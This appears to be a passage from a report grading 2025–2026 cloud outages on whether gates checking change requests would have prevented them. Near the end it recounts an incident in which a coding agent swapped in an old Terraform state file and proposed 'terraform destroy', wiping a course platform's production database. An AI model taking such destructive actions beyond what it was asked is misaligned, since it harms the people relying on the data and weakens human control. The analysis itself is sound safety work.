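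Another Azure outage, one day earlier, shows a different weakness of rules based on the clock. At 09:38 UTC on Tuesday 29 September, Microsoft began a planned deployment in its Sweden Central region. During the region's peak hours, the deployment emptied a service's caches, which hold copies of frequently used data. Two defects made the service bypass its caches for most lookups, and traffic to the system behind it rose to about 20 times normal. It was late morning on a working day in Sweden, so a rule that limits changes to office hours, like the one at Site B, would have allowed the deployment. Such a rule ensures that engineers are available if something fails, but office hours can also be when use is heaviest.

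### Where a check would have found the fault

These cases suggest a distinction between checking a request, checking what it generates, and checking how the system responds. The table shows what each check would have found.

| Outage | Request | What it generated | System's response | Strict grade | Generous grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Acceptable, unless the blank fields were required | A policy with blank fields | Service Control crashes on reading it | Needs system state | Stopped by type |
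| Cloudflare, November | Acceptable | A file with more than 200 features | The proxy crashes on loading it | Needs system state | Stopped by type |
| Cloudflare, December | Acceptable under the procedure | A valid setting | The older proxy returns errors | Needs system state | Stopped by policy |
| Microsoft 365 | None at the time | Nothing to check | Servers stop responding under load | Outside the gate | Outside the gate |
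| Azure gateways | None at the time | A surge of delayed updates | The control plane falls behind | Outside the gate | Stopped by policy |

Checking what a request generates can be as simple as a type check, but the check has to run in the right place. To foresee the outage, whoever approved Cloudflare's permission change would have needed to know that another program read the descriptions of those tables. Testing the feature file is much easier and works whatever caused the file to grow. For an operator, this means checking data wherever automation sends it to many machines, even if no agent has access to that point. He and Yu's gateway controls every path by which an agent can change its target, but the feature file reached the proxies by a path that no agent would have used.

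The distinction also affects how a gate measures blast radius. Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that the Google outage and both Cloudflare outages involved changes that spread worldwide at once. A gate could have detected this from the request only in Cloudflare's December outage, when the target was every server. Cloudflare's November request concerned a database cluster, and Google's policy went into regional tables. A limit on the number of targets in a request would not have detected the worldwide effect of the November change or the Google change.

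Some harm appears only when the system responds to a change. An operator can look for it beforehand in a test copy, or during the rollout through staged execution. Either method would probably have caught the problem with Cloudflare's December change, which failed almost immediately. The Microsoft 365 update had already passed a staged deployment and three months of normal use, and by the time its defect mattered, no change was awaiting approval. Isolated servers began to fail after the Teams traffic moved, up to 15 hours before the main outage. Microsoft would have needed a check that kept running after the last change was complete to act on that warning.

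## Outages that a type or policy check would probably have stopped

A gate is most likely to prevent an outage when the mistake is already in the request, because the request lists the wrong targets or far too many of them. Large outages at Atlassian, AWS and Cloudflare each began when a person or program removed more than intended, and a rule of one or two lines would probably have prevented each one. It is less clear whether anyone would have written that rule in time.

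### Atlassian, 5 April 2022

Atlassian sells software for planning and tracking work, such as Jira. Each customer has a site that holds all its Atlassian products and any apps it has added. After building the functions of one app, Insight, into a Jira product, Atlassian needed to delete the old app from the sites that still had it. According to Atlassian's post-incident review (2022), one team asked another to run an existing deletion script, but supplied the identifiers of the customers' sites instead of the identifiers of the app on those sites.

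The script called an interface that accepted identifiers for either apps or whole sites and deleted whichever it was given, without any warning. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back, because Atlassian had procedures for restoring a single site but not hundreds at once.

Atlassian's precautions didn't catch the mistake. Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which interface it called and how, but not the identifiers. A run in the test environment couldn't reveal the mistake because the identifiers didn't exist there. The first live run correctly deleted the app from 30 sites, but it used a list that dated from before the misunderstanding, so it tested the script and not the next list, which contained the error.

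The remedy is to give the two kinds of identifier different types and split the interface into two operations:

```
delete_app(targets: list of AppID)
delete_site(targets: list of SiteID)
```

A call to delete_app that contains a SiteID then fails the type check, so the site isn't deleted. An agent could still call delete_site by mistake, but the error would be in the operation's name, which Atlassian's reviewers were already checking.

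A type check can't tell the identifiers apart if both are random strings in the same format. Either each identifier has to include its kind, as in "site-4821", or the gate has to look it up in its own list of sites, which would be a policy check. Atlassian certainly had a record of each identifier's kind, because its interface deleted whichever kind of object the identifier belonged to. The generous grade is therefore "stopped by type".

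For the strict grade, the evidence comes from a statement by Atlassian's chief technology officer. As TechRadar (2022) quotes him, the script had one mode that marked data for deletion, for everyday use, and another that deleted data permanently, for legal compliance. Someone had run it in the wrong mode as well as with the wrong list. A gate could have enforced the company's own distinction:

```
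if mode is "permanently delete" and the request cites no compliance case:
    refuse
```

The strict grade is "stopped by policy". The policy protects less than separate types would, because after a refusal somebody could have run the same list in the everyday mode. Customers might then still have lost access to their sites, but Atlassian could probably have restored them much sooner.

### AWS, 28 February 2017

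Many websites and other AWS services store files in Amazon S3. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) reports that an engineer investigating slow billing software followed an established playbook that called for removing a few servers. The engineer was authorized to do this but entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed a larger set of servers, including some that supported two other subsystems. One of these, the index, records the location of every object stored in the region.

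Both subsystems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown a great deal in that time, and the restart took longer than expected. The service returned to normal at 1:54 p.m. Pacific time, more than four hours after the command.

A rule about who may remove servers would have allowed the request. A rule about what must remain would not:

```
for each subsystem that would lose servers:
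    remaining = servers in service now - servers to be removed
    if remaining < minimum for that subsystem:
        refuse
```

Suppose the index has 1,000 servers and needs at least 800. The gate allows a command that removes 10, since 990 would remain, but blocks one that removes 300, since only 700 would remain. The rule has to cover every subsystem that loses servers, because a check on the billing subsystem alone would have missed the damage to the index.

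AWS added a safeguard of this kind after the outage and made the tool remove servers more slowly. The safeguard depends on how many servers are currently in service, so the strict grade is "needs system state". The generous grade is "stopped by policy", because a careful operator could have set a simpler limit, such as 20 servers per request, which the gate can apply without checking the system. The simpler limit is easier to get around, since 15 requests for 20 servers each would all pass. The rule on remaining capacity would refuse the eleventh request, because the first ten would have reduced the index to its minimum.

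A type check would probably not have helped. AWS does not say which input was wrong, but if the engineer typed 300 instead of 30, the input was still a whole number. If the engineer named the wrong subsystem, that name was presumably valid too.

### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Some of Cloudflare's customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces the routes to them. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, Cloudflare's staff did part of the work by hand. After the outages of November and December 2025, the company set out to replace risky manual steps with automation. Its engineers wrote a cleanup job that would regularly look for prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them.

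*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) includes the code that failed. The job queried the service that stores customers' IP addresses for a list of prefixes to delete, but its query contained the setting "pending_delete" with no value. The server was written to limit its results to prefixes awaiting deletion only if that setting had a value. Because the value was empty, the server returned every prefix, and the job began deleting them.

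Between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC the job withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes, roughly a quarter, before an engineer stopped it. Customers or engineers restored about 800 that evening by announcing the routes again. The other 300 had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, so engineers had to send those settings to every machine on the edge of the network, which they finished doing at 23:03. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists the failure, although it was smaller than Cloudflare's two outages of late 2025.

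Either of two checks could have prevented most or all of the damage:

```
Type check:  pending_delete must be "true" or "false"
Limit:       one job may withdraw at most 43 prefixes an hour
             (1% of 4,306)
```

The type check would have rejected the query before the job had anything to delete. But the query only read data, so many gates would have allowed it automatically. The deletions that followed would have passed a type check, because each one named a real prefix in the correct format.

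The type check also catches only this error. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, writes that he first assumed the job had left out the filter altogether, a mistake he has seen several times. A query without the filter would have been a valid request for all prefixes, so the type check would have allowed it and the job would have done the same damage.

The limit works in both cases because it doesn't depend on why the list was too long. The job withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute, so it would have reached the limit of 43 in two minutes, and Cloudflare would have lost 1% of the prefixes instead of 25%. If the job had to submit its whole list first, the gate could have refused all 4,306 deletions before the first one. The gate has to count deletions by job and by hour, because a limit per request wouldn't stop a job that sends a separate request for each prefix.

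Cloudflare plans both a stricter format for such settings and a circuit breaker that halts changes when withdrawals are too fast or too broad. A third option would be to require a matching customer request for every deletion. Unlike a limit on speed or breadth, this would stop even one wrong deletion, but the gate would need current data from Cloudflare's database.

The generous grade is "stopped by type" and the strict grade is "stopped by policy", because guidance on such limits had been public since 2018. Both grades depend on the gate checking what the job did. If it had checked only the software release that introduced the job, it would have allowed the release as an ordinary deployment. Counting the job's actions is reasonable because the job was taking over a manual task, and an agent with the same task would have submitted the deletions itself.

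### Wrong targets and wrong quantities

In all three outages, the action was destructive and had a definite list of targets, but the list had the wrong kind of target or the wrong number of them. Nobody needed to know about traffic, dependencies or hidden bugs to see the error. But it is visible only if the request states what it is supposed to affect. Atlassian's interface received an identifier with no statement that an app was meant, so a gate would have had nothing to compare it with. At Site B, by contrast, the list was correct, because the request named the two routes that the company wanted to withdraw.

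*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes two earlier cases of the same pattern at Google. In the first, an engineer tried to send one rack of machines in Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of files close to users, to have their disks erased. A bug in a query sent every machine in the network instead, and the manual cleanup took two days. In the second, a script for retiring old network switches began to match all the load balancers that handled traffic into the data centres, because the underlying data had changed. The load balancers kept working only because they had received no signal that they were retired.

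The causes differed, but automation did the damage in the same way both times. Google therefore built one central service that other automation must consult before it acts. A program submits its proposed action and the targets, and the service returns a yes or no with a reason. One example rule lets automation retire at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers per hour. Perot and Schulman report that the service, which dates from 2009, has prevented many outages, but they give no count.

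Limits are less useful against small mistakes. Google's book on site reliability engineering describes how automation wiped a large database cluster. Engineers had left the first disk of each machine unused to make the database faster. A year later, a program took an unused first disk to mean that the machine held no data. As at Cloudflare, the software deleted data because something was missing. A limit on how many machines the program could wipe in an hour would have saved most of the cluster, but it would not have stopped the program from wiping a single machine on the same false assumption.

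### Whether the rules are obvious only afterwards

These rules may look obvious only because we know how the outages happened. *The problem with counterfactuals* (2019) argues that engineers feel better when they ask why people didn't act differently, but don't improve their systems that way, and that they should ask why an action made sense at the time. Slides published by the computing association USENIX (2019) describe counterfactual reasoning as explaining real events with a story about events that didn't happen.

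The people involved in these outages had good reasons for what they did. Atlassian's script had just worked on 30 sites, and the AWS engineer was following an established playbook. Cloudflare's engineers were automating a step because doing it by hand was dangerous. They had tested the process a customer would follow, but not what happened when the job ran by itself.

The objection is strong against the type check on "pending_delete". As with the blank fields at Google Cloud, an engineer who had thought of an empty value would probably have made the server handle it. The objection also applies to mandatory coding rules that Cloudflare has since adopted. One of them bans the programming shortcut that crashed the proxy in November 2025, but engineers learned from that crash that they needed the ban.

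Limits on quantity depend less on hindsight. An operator can write one knowing only that deleting a great many things at once would be bad, without foreseeing the bug or misunderstanding that would cause it. Google had such limits eight years before the S3 outage. Perot and Schulman's talk made them public before the Atlassian and Cloudflare outages, but a year too late to guide AWS.

Someone could still choose the limit with hindsight, so a fairer test is to use limits that other people had set for other systems. One is Google's 1% per hour. Another comes from Entra Connect, which copies user accounts from a company's own directory to Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft, it blocks any update with more than 500 deletions by default.

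| Outage | 1% per hour | 500 deletions per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Allowed: under 0.4% of customers | Stopped: 883 sites |
| AWS S3 | Almost certainly stopped: a "significant portion" of capacity | Cannot tell: number of servers not published |
| Cloudflare | Stopped after 43 prefixes | Stopped: 4,306 prefixes on the list |

The borrowed limits do fairly well, which is some evidence that the rules didn't depend on hindsight. But Google's 1% limit would have allowed the deletion of 883 Atlassian sites, because Atlassian had more than 200,000 customers. A percentage limit suits interchangeable servers, where losing a few makes little difference, but it works poorly for customers' sites, because each customer who loses a site loses everything on it, however many others are unaffected.

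*The same incident never happens twice* argues that past incidents are useful only as a guide to future ones. By that standard, a general limit on deletions is more useful than a rule about one setting, because the next faulty job will probably have a different bug.

### The cost in legitimate work

Operators often have good reasons to delete things in bulk, and a limit on quantity can block those deletions along with the harmful ones. AWS describes removing capacity as one of its core operational processes. If a company let 600 seasonal workers go each January, Entra Connect would block the whole update every year. Accounts that should close that day would stay open, which could itself be a security problem.

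An administrator can inspect the list, turn the protection off, run the update and turn the protection back on, but any other deletion can also go through in the meantime. Microsoft advises companies that often exceed the limit to raise it instead of disabling the protection. A related Entra service holds the deletions until an administrator allows or rejects them, so the protection stays on for everything else. Tying the approval to a digest of the exact list, as in the UT Austin design, would be safer still.

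Frequent false rejections also weaken the review that follows them. If a limit stops 42 bulk deletions in a year and only two are mistakes, the reviewer may start to approve them without reading the list. Raising the limit reduces false rejections but lets larger mistakes through.

Google's service allows overrides, such as when an urgent security patch has to reach machines faster than the usual rate. Each override applies to particular targets or actions and expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to restore the rule. Someone with the authority must still grant the override, and that person might be hard to reach during an emergency.

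Limits delay legitimate work less when each type of object has its own. If Atlassian's gate could distinguish apps from sites, it could allow thousands of app deletions a day and only a handful of site deletions. With one limit of 50 deletions a day for both, removing the old app from 883 sites would have taken 18 days.

Right after its outage, Atlassian blocked all bulk deletion of sites. It could hardly keep that rule forever, because the law sometimes requires companies to delete data permanently. By August, Atlassian (2022) had reduced the number of internal services that could delete sites and had begun to introduce delayed deletion. In the design Atlassian (2022) described in November, the system would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, and the site's administrators could ask for it back during that time. The delay is a safeguard against wrong requests that get through.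 A mistaken deletion would still cause an outage, because users can't reach a suspended site, but Atlassian could end it without rebuilding the site from backups.

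## A graded count of the major outages of 2025 and 2026

The last three sections grouped outages by type of failure, so the size of each group doesn't indicate how common that type is. An estimate needs a sample that somebody else chose for another purpose. Two published lists, with 21 entries in total, provide one.

*11 biggest network outages and application failures of 2025* (Dubie, 2026) reports the eleven outages that the monitoring company ThousandEyes considered most notable that year. *The Top Internet Outages of 2025* (Hicks) is ThousandEyes' original review of the same eleven and describes some of the causes more fully. For 2026, Haranas lists the year's ten biggest cloud outages in the trade magazine CRN. CRN's July version of that list, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), adds details about several of the outages.

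Each entry counts once, even if it covers several outages, and takes the grade of the outage with the widest known effect. For example, ThousandEyes has a single entry for the Azure Front Door outages of 9 and 29 October 2025, although there were two on 9 October alone. According to the timeline in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), Microsoft took its management websites off Front Door around noon that day and began moving them back at 19:39 UTC, but they were failing again four minutes later. The 29 October outage affected customers worldwide, so the entry takes that outage's grade.

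When a list and an operator disagree about the cause of an outage, this count uses the operator's account. Haranas traces the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 to a network capacity upgrade and a hidden bug, which would mean a change triggered it. Microsoft attributes it to planned maintenance, a shift of Teams traffic and the daily peak, and says that AI tooling did not cause the change. The grades for Asana, Slack, X, Zoom, Spotify and Commonwealth Bank are based on ThousandEyes' review, which gives each company only a paragraph or two. Fuller postmortems could change some of these grades.

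| Date | Operator | Trigger | Strict grade | Generous grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 Feb 2025 | Asana | Configuration change | Cannot tell | Stopped by policy | Contents unclear, but probably not staged |
| 26 Feb 2025 | Slack | Database maintenance | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Contents unclear |
| 10 Mar 2025 | X | Not named | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Symptoms only |
| 16 Apr 2025 | Zoom | Loss of records one level above Zoom's DNS | Outside the gate | Outside the gate | Zoom doesn't run those servers |
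| 16 Apr 2025 | Spotify | Not named | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Symptoms only |
| 12 Jun 2025 | Google Cloud | Quota policy with blank fields | Needs system state | Stopped by type | A rule could have required values |
| 14 Jul 2025 | Cloudflare | Change that activated an older error | Needs system state | Stopped by policy | Harm visible in the resulting routes |
| 2 Oct 2025 | Commonwealth Bank | Not named | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Shared system failed, reason unclear |
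| 19–20 Oct 2025 | AWS | Outdated DNS plan | Needs system state | Stopped by policy | Plans could have had an expiry time |
| 29 Oct 2025 | Microsoft (Azure Front Door) | Valid customer changes | Needs system state | Needs system state | Crash came after the health checks |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Cloudflare | Database permission change | Needs system state | Stopped by type | Resulting file was too large |
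| 14 Jan 2026 | Verizon | Not named | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Verizon ruled out only a cyberattack |
| 21–22 Jan 2026 | Microsoft 365 | Not named for the second day | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Symptoms only |
| 20 Feb 2026 | Cloudflare | Cleanup job with an empty setting | Stopped by policy | Stopped by type | Limits on deletions were known practice |
| Mar 2026 | AWS | Drone strikes | Outside the gate | Outside the gate | No change |
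| 2 Apr or 24 Jul 2026 | Microsoft 365 | Unclear | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Two outages fit the entry |
| May 2026 | AWS | Cooling failure | Outside the gate | Outside the gate | No change |
| 10 Jun 2026 | Google (Gemini) | Not named | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Latent defect known, trigger not |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Not named | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cause found but not described |
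| Oct 2026 | Google Cloud (London) | Power cable fault | Outside the gate | Outside the gate | No change |
| 12 Nov 2026 | Microsoft 365 | Peak traffic | Outside the gate | Outside the gate | No change at the time |

### Entries that needed a decision

Asana's first outage began when a configuration change overloaded its server logs and made the servers restart. Asana rolled the change back, but a similar outage the next day lasted about 20 minutes. The company then switched to staged rollouts, which suggests that the earlier changes had reached many servers at once. ThousandEyes doesn't describe what the changes contained, so the strict grade is "cannot tell". On the generous reading, a careful operator could have required staged rollouts, and a gate can check for that in the request. The rule would probably have limited the outage to a few servers rather than prevented it. Slack's nine-hour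 outage also began with a change, a maintenance action that overloaded its databases, but nothing in the account suggests which rule might have stopped it.

Cloudflare's outage of July 2025 resembles its November outage. Someone had introduced a configuration error weeks earlier, and an unrelated change activated it. The routes to 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public DNS service, then disappeared from the internet for about an hour. A gate that checked only the later request would have found no sign of a DNS problem. Comparing the routes before and after the change would have shown the loss, so the strict grade is "needs system state". The generous reading treats the resulting withdrawals as a separate proposal, which a careful operator could have blocked with a rule that nothing may withdraw such important routes unless the original request names them.

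Zoom's own servers stayed healthy, but the records that direct the rest of the internet to them had vanished from the servers that handle a whole top-level domain, such as ".com". A gate at Zoom would not have controlled those top-level servers.

Google's account of the Gemini outage is detailed but may still not be enough to grade it. Google traced the failure to the design of a database index, a structure that speeds up searches. Many rows had similar values in one column, so requests piled up on a few parts of the database. This defect was latent, and Google doesn't say in its account what changed on 10 June to activate it. The change could have been a deployment or more data.

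Two outages fit CRN's "Microsoft 365 Outage" entry. Hicks and Collins (2026), in *Why Localized Failures Go Global*, describe one on 2 April, when some of Microsoft's infrastructure in the central United States became degraded for reasons Microsoft didn't give. The other was on 24 July. Microsoft ended it by reverting a recent networking change, according to the University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026). Neither account describes the contents of a change, so both outages get the same grade. In January, Microsoft blamed the first of two consecutive outages on another company's network. It didn't say what triggered the second, which drew more than 15,000 user reports.

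Some notices are too short to grade. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) covers an outage of nearly three hours on 24 August. Anthropic announced after 37 minutes that it had identified the cause, but never described the cause in the notice.

A fault in an underground cable triggered the power failure in London, and Google also reported that a misconfigured controller did not check the position of a circuit breaker. Someone may have configured that controller through a request that a gate could have examined, but the count classifies outages by trigger, so this one is outside the gate's scope.

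### The result

| Grade | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the gate | 5 | 5 |
| Stopped by type | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped by policy | 1 | 3 |
| Needs system state | 5 | 1 |
| Shows only in operation | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot tell | 10 | 9 |

Eight of the 21 entries are known to have begun with a change: Asana, Slack, Google Cloud in June 2025, AWS in October 2025, Azure Front Door, and Cloudflare's three. The next table gives shares of all 21 entries and of these eight. A change counts as well-formed but wrong if its grade is "needs system state" or "shows only in operation".

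| Measure | Strict | 95% interval | Generous | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by type or policy, of all 21 | 1 (5%) | 1–23% | 6 (29%) | 14–50% |
| Well-formed but wrong, of all 21 | 5 (24%) | 11–45% | 1 (5%) | 1–23% |
| Stopped by type or policy, of the 8 | 1 (13%) | 2–47% | 6 (75%) | 41–93% |
| Well-formed but wrong, of the 8 | 5 (63%) | 31–86% | 1 (13%) | 2–47% |

These are Wilson intervals: if we drew many random samples of the same size and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. With p as the observed share, n as the number of outages and z = 1.96, the limits are:

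(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For one outage in 21, this gives 0.8% to 22.7%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), gives −4% to 14%, but a share can't be negative. The intervals measure only the uncertainty from having so few cases and don't correct for how the lists were compiled.

On the strict reading, the gate would have allowed five well-formed but wrong changes for every one it stopped. On the generous reading, it would have stopped six for every one it allowed. The answer depends heavily on which rules we assume the operator would have written. The earlier illustration of 8–14%, which covered only type checks on configuration, falls between the two readings.

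The entries graded "cannot tell" add further uncertainty. The strict share stays at 5% if the gate would have stopped none of them and rises to 52% if it would have stopped all ten. Excluding them gives 1 of 11 (9%) on the strict reading and 6 of 12 (50%) on the generous one, but this assumes that the unexplained outages resemble the explained ones, which there is little reason to believe.

No entry has the grade "shows only in operation", partly because the grade depends on whether a model, simulation or test could have predicted the harm. After an outage, people can usually imagine a test that would have. The grades don't account for whether operators could run such tests on every change.

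### The judgements that matter most

Because the sample is so small, regrading one outage changes the result by about five percentage points across all entries and by 12.5 points among those triggered by a change. Three uncertainties could change the number of outages stopped by type or policy.

| Doubtful point | If resolved for the gate | If resolved against it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Google require values in the blank fields? | Strict count rises from 1 to 2 | Generous count falls from 6 to 5 |
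| Did Asana's change break an accepted rule on staging? | Strict count rises from 1 to 2 | Generous count falls from 6 to 5 |
| Does the gate examine what Cloudflare's automation produces? | Strict count rises from 1 to 2 | Strict count falls from 1 to 0, generous from 6 to 3 |

The last point has the largest effect because it applies to all three Cloudflare entries. A gate that examined only engineers' requests would have allowed the change behind each outage. In November, the proxy's code already contained the limit on features, so a gate that examined the file and stopped it would satisfy even the strict reading.

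If all three points go in the gate's favour, the strict count rises to 4 of 21 (19%). If all three go against it, the generous count falls to 1 of 21 (5%), the AWS outage. The first two points depend on facts that Google and Asana know. An operator can settle the third by choosing where to put the gate.

### A check against Azure's own reviews

Microsoft's reviews of Azure outages are a separate, much more detailed sample. Nine reviews, of outages between January and September 2026, are suitable for grading, although two are preliminary. None of the nine outages is among the 21 entries.

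| Date in 2026 | Trigger | Strict grade | Generous grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 and 29 Jan | Large cache entries that refreshed too often | Outside the gate | Outside the gate |
| 2 Feb | Security job with the wrong targets | Stopped by policy | Stopped by policy |
| 7 Feb | Transformer failure | Outside the gate | Outside the gate |
| 9 Mar | Settings that the running software did not support | Needs system state | Stopped by policy |
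| 24 Apr | Lock contention in normal operation | Outside the gate | Outside the gate |
| 29 May | Lightning, then cooling faults | Outside the gate | Outside the gate |
| 23 Jul | Repair that withdrew too many routes | Needs system state | Stopped by policy |
| 29 Sep | Deployment that emptied caches at peak time | Needs system state | Stopped by policy |
| 30 Sep | Delayed updates that resumed together | Outside the gate | Stopped by policy |

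The 2 February outage is the only one in this sample that a gate would have stopped on the strict reading. Microsoft was running a job to turn off anonymous access to its storage accounts, except where a service explicitly needed it. Because of a data synchronisation problem, the job also changed accounts on the list of exceptions. Those accounts held small programs that Azure installs on new machines, so customers in many regions couldn't create or expand virtual machines. GitHub jobs that needed new machines queued until they timed out.

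The job violated an exception in Microsoft's own policy, which meets the strict standard. But the gate would have needed a correct list of exceptions. If it had used the same unsynchronised data as the job, it would have approved every target, and the strict count for Azure would be zero. A reviewer might also have had less reason to question the job because it was enforcing a security policy.

On 9 March, an update to the GPT-5.2 model turned on settings that the software running the model did not yet support. Support for a setting depends on the version in production, so the strict grade is "needs system state". The generous reading assumes that the request named the version and that the gate had its own table of which settings each version accepts. The rollout was staged, but the early stages had too few copies of the model for the fault to appear.

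The April outage is a borderline case because an update made it worse but didn't trigger it. The outage began during normal operation, when tasks in one part of a control plane service blocked each other. Microsoft first suspected that a recent update was the trigger, and later confirmed that the update had introduced a fault. That fault slowed recovery and helped cause an automatic switch to backup copies to fail. Microsoft didn't attribute the January outage to a change either. In that outage, some unusually large and heavily used cache entries refreshed too often and overloaded the systems behind them.

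The generous grade for the 29 September outage assumes a rule against deployments during a region's busiest hours. Checking the rule requires only the current time and a schedule of those hours. The rule might not have prevented the outage completely, because two defects would still have made the service bypass its caches if the deployment had happened at a quieter time.

A gate would have stopped one of the nine Azure outages (11%) on the strict reading and five (56%) on the generous one. Both shares are about twice those in the main count, mostly because the main count includes entries that lack an adequate account. Without those entries, the main count's shares are 9% and 50%, close to the Azure result. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both sets of grades rely on the same rules and the same judgement.

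The Azure result also shows a weakness in the generous reading. Five of the nine outages involved something a gate could have examined, counting the delayed updates of 30 September, and on that reading the gate would have stopped all five. A real gate would be unlikely to do so well, so hindsight has probably influenced these grades, even though we counted only rules that operators could have written beforehand.

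Starting the sample a month earlier, in December 2025, would have added three outages and raised the strict share from 1 of 9 to 3 of 12, or 25%. Microsoft had two of them, in its clouds for China and for the US government, after automation replaced access keys that only people were supposed to replace. The service responsible for the keys had wrongly left automatic replacement on when it registered them. A rule against automatically replacing manually managed keys would have stopped both outages, and Microsoft already distinguished those keys from automatically managed ones. In the third outage, a staged configuration change went smoothly until it reached a more heavily loaded group of servers, and customers noticed errors more than two days later.

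### Biases in the sample

The 21 entries are a tiny and unusual selection. *H1 2026 Cloud and SaaS Reliability Report* (Barua, 2026) counts 30,246 outages at 1,082 providers in the first half of 2026. Hicks and Collins report 1,290 network outages worldwide in March. An outage usually becomes famous because it affects many people. For example, users in 74 countries and territories reported the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 within about an hour (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). The gate might do better or worse against the thousands of smaller outages. Simple mistakes that a type check could catch may be more common among them, but so may failures of a single machine.

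The share of outages that began with a change also depends heavily on the choice of list. Seven of ThousandEyes' eleven entries for 2025 are known to have begun with a change, but only one of CRN's ten for 2026. Changes are unlikely to have become so much safer in a year. CRN included drone strikes, a power failure and a cooling failure, whereas ThousandEyes chose outages with lessons about diagnosing networks and applications. Other lists for 2025 differ too. IncidentHub's *Major Cloud Outages of 2025* includes PagerDuty and two outages at OpenAI, and CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* includes Salesforce and SentinelOne. CRN's July list for 2026 included June outages of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, one of which Microsoft traced to a recent deployment, but the December list omits them.

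Across both lists, changes are known to have triggered 38% of the outages, compared with 68% at Google. If all eight entries without a known trigger also began with a change, the share would be 76%. The lists are therefore compatible with Google's figure, but they leave a wide range of possible shares.

Cyberattacks are probably underrepresented. CRN's July article cites a report by the software company Splunk in which security incidents account for about 30% of downtime events. None of the 21 entries is known to be a security incident, although the symptoms at X resembled an attack. A gate for agents' changes would have nothing to check in most attacks, so including more of them would lower the share of outages stopped.

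Operators also decide how much to disclose, which affects which outages can be graded. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), a notice about the outage of 29 October 2025, gives the cause only as a "problematic configuration change". From that notice alone, the grade would be "cannot tell". Microsoft's later account describes the background task and the delayed crash, which supports "needs system state". Cloudflare publishes unusually detailed postmortems and accounts for three of the eight entries known to have begun with a change, so the results reflect its systems more than, say, Verizon's.

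This could bias the strict result against the gate if companies that publish detailed postmortems resemble Company B, whose validator had already rejected most of the simple mistakes. The evidence here isn't enough to confirm that they do.

The count leaves out near misses, as companies' incident statistics do, so it estimates only what a gate would add to the checks operators already had.

Finally, one reader assigned all the grades. The two evaluators in the study by Liu and colleagues agreed closely, but they were classifying misconfigurations with known solutions. Deciding which rule a company could reasonably have written is more speculative, so a second reader would probably disagree with these grades more often, especially the generous ones.

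## What catalogues of AI agent incidents show

The graded count assumes that agents would propose the same changes as the people and ordinary automation behind those outages. Incidents caused by agents are a partial test of this assumption. Three well-known incidents, at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and AWS, were much smaller than the outages in the count, but they can be graded with the same five questions. According to one of the catalogues of agent incidents that researchers have compiled, safeguards around the AI system would have fully prevented 40 of 52 incidents, or 77%. By contrast, a gate would have stopped only 5–29% of the cloud outages. The two figures measure different things, partly because the victims started with different safeguards.

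### DataTalks.Club, 26 February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev explains how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. Terraform records what it manages in a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything listed there. The deletion came about in five steps:

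1. Grigorev was moving another website to AWS. To save $5–10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although the agent advised keeping them separate.
2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed and began to create everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources and stopped it partway.
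3. He told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files, including the state file, to the new computer.
4. The agent unpacked these files and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then proposed "terraform destroy", on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.
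5. The old state file described the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers. The automatic backups disappeared too.

AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it after 24 hours.

A gate that examined only the command could not have identified the resources it would delete, because they were listed in the state file. But Terraform can produce a plan that lists those resources, and a gate could compare the plan with its own list of production resources. A rule against deleting anything on the production list would have stopped the command. AWS and Terraform both offered such a rule as a setting, deletion protection, which Grigorev turned on the next day. The grade is "stopped by policy" on both readings. The strict grade is debatable because Grigorev may not have known about the setting.

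Grigorev was in effect the reviewer, and he let the change through. He had only the agent's explanation to judge. That explanation would have been reasonable if the state file had listed only the duplicates. About an hour earlier, a list of resources had alerted him. If he had needed to approve the exact list of deletions, as in the UT Austin design, he might have noticed the production database on it.

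Fortune (2026) reports that the root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop. However, the destroy command triggered the incident, and a gate could have blocked that command.

### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

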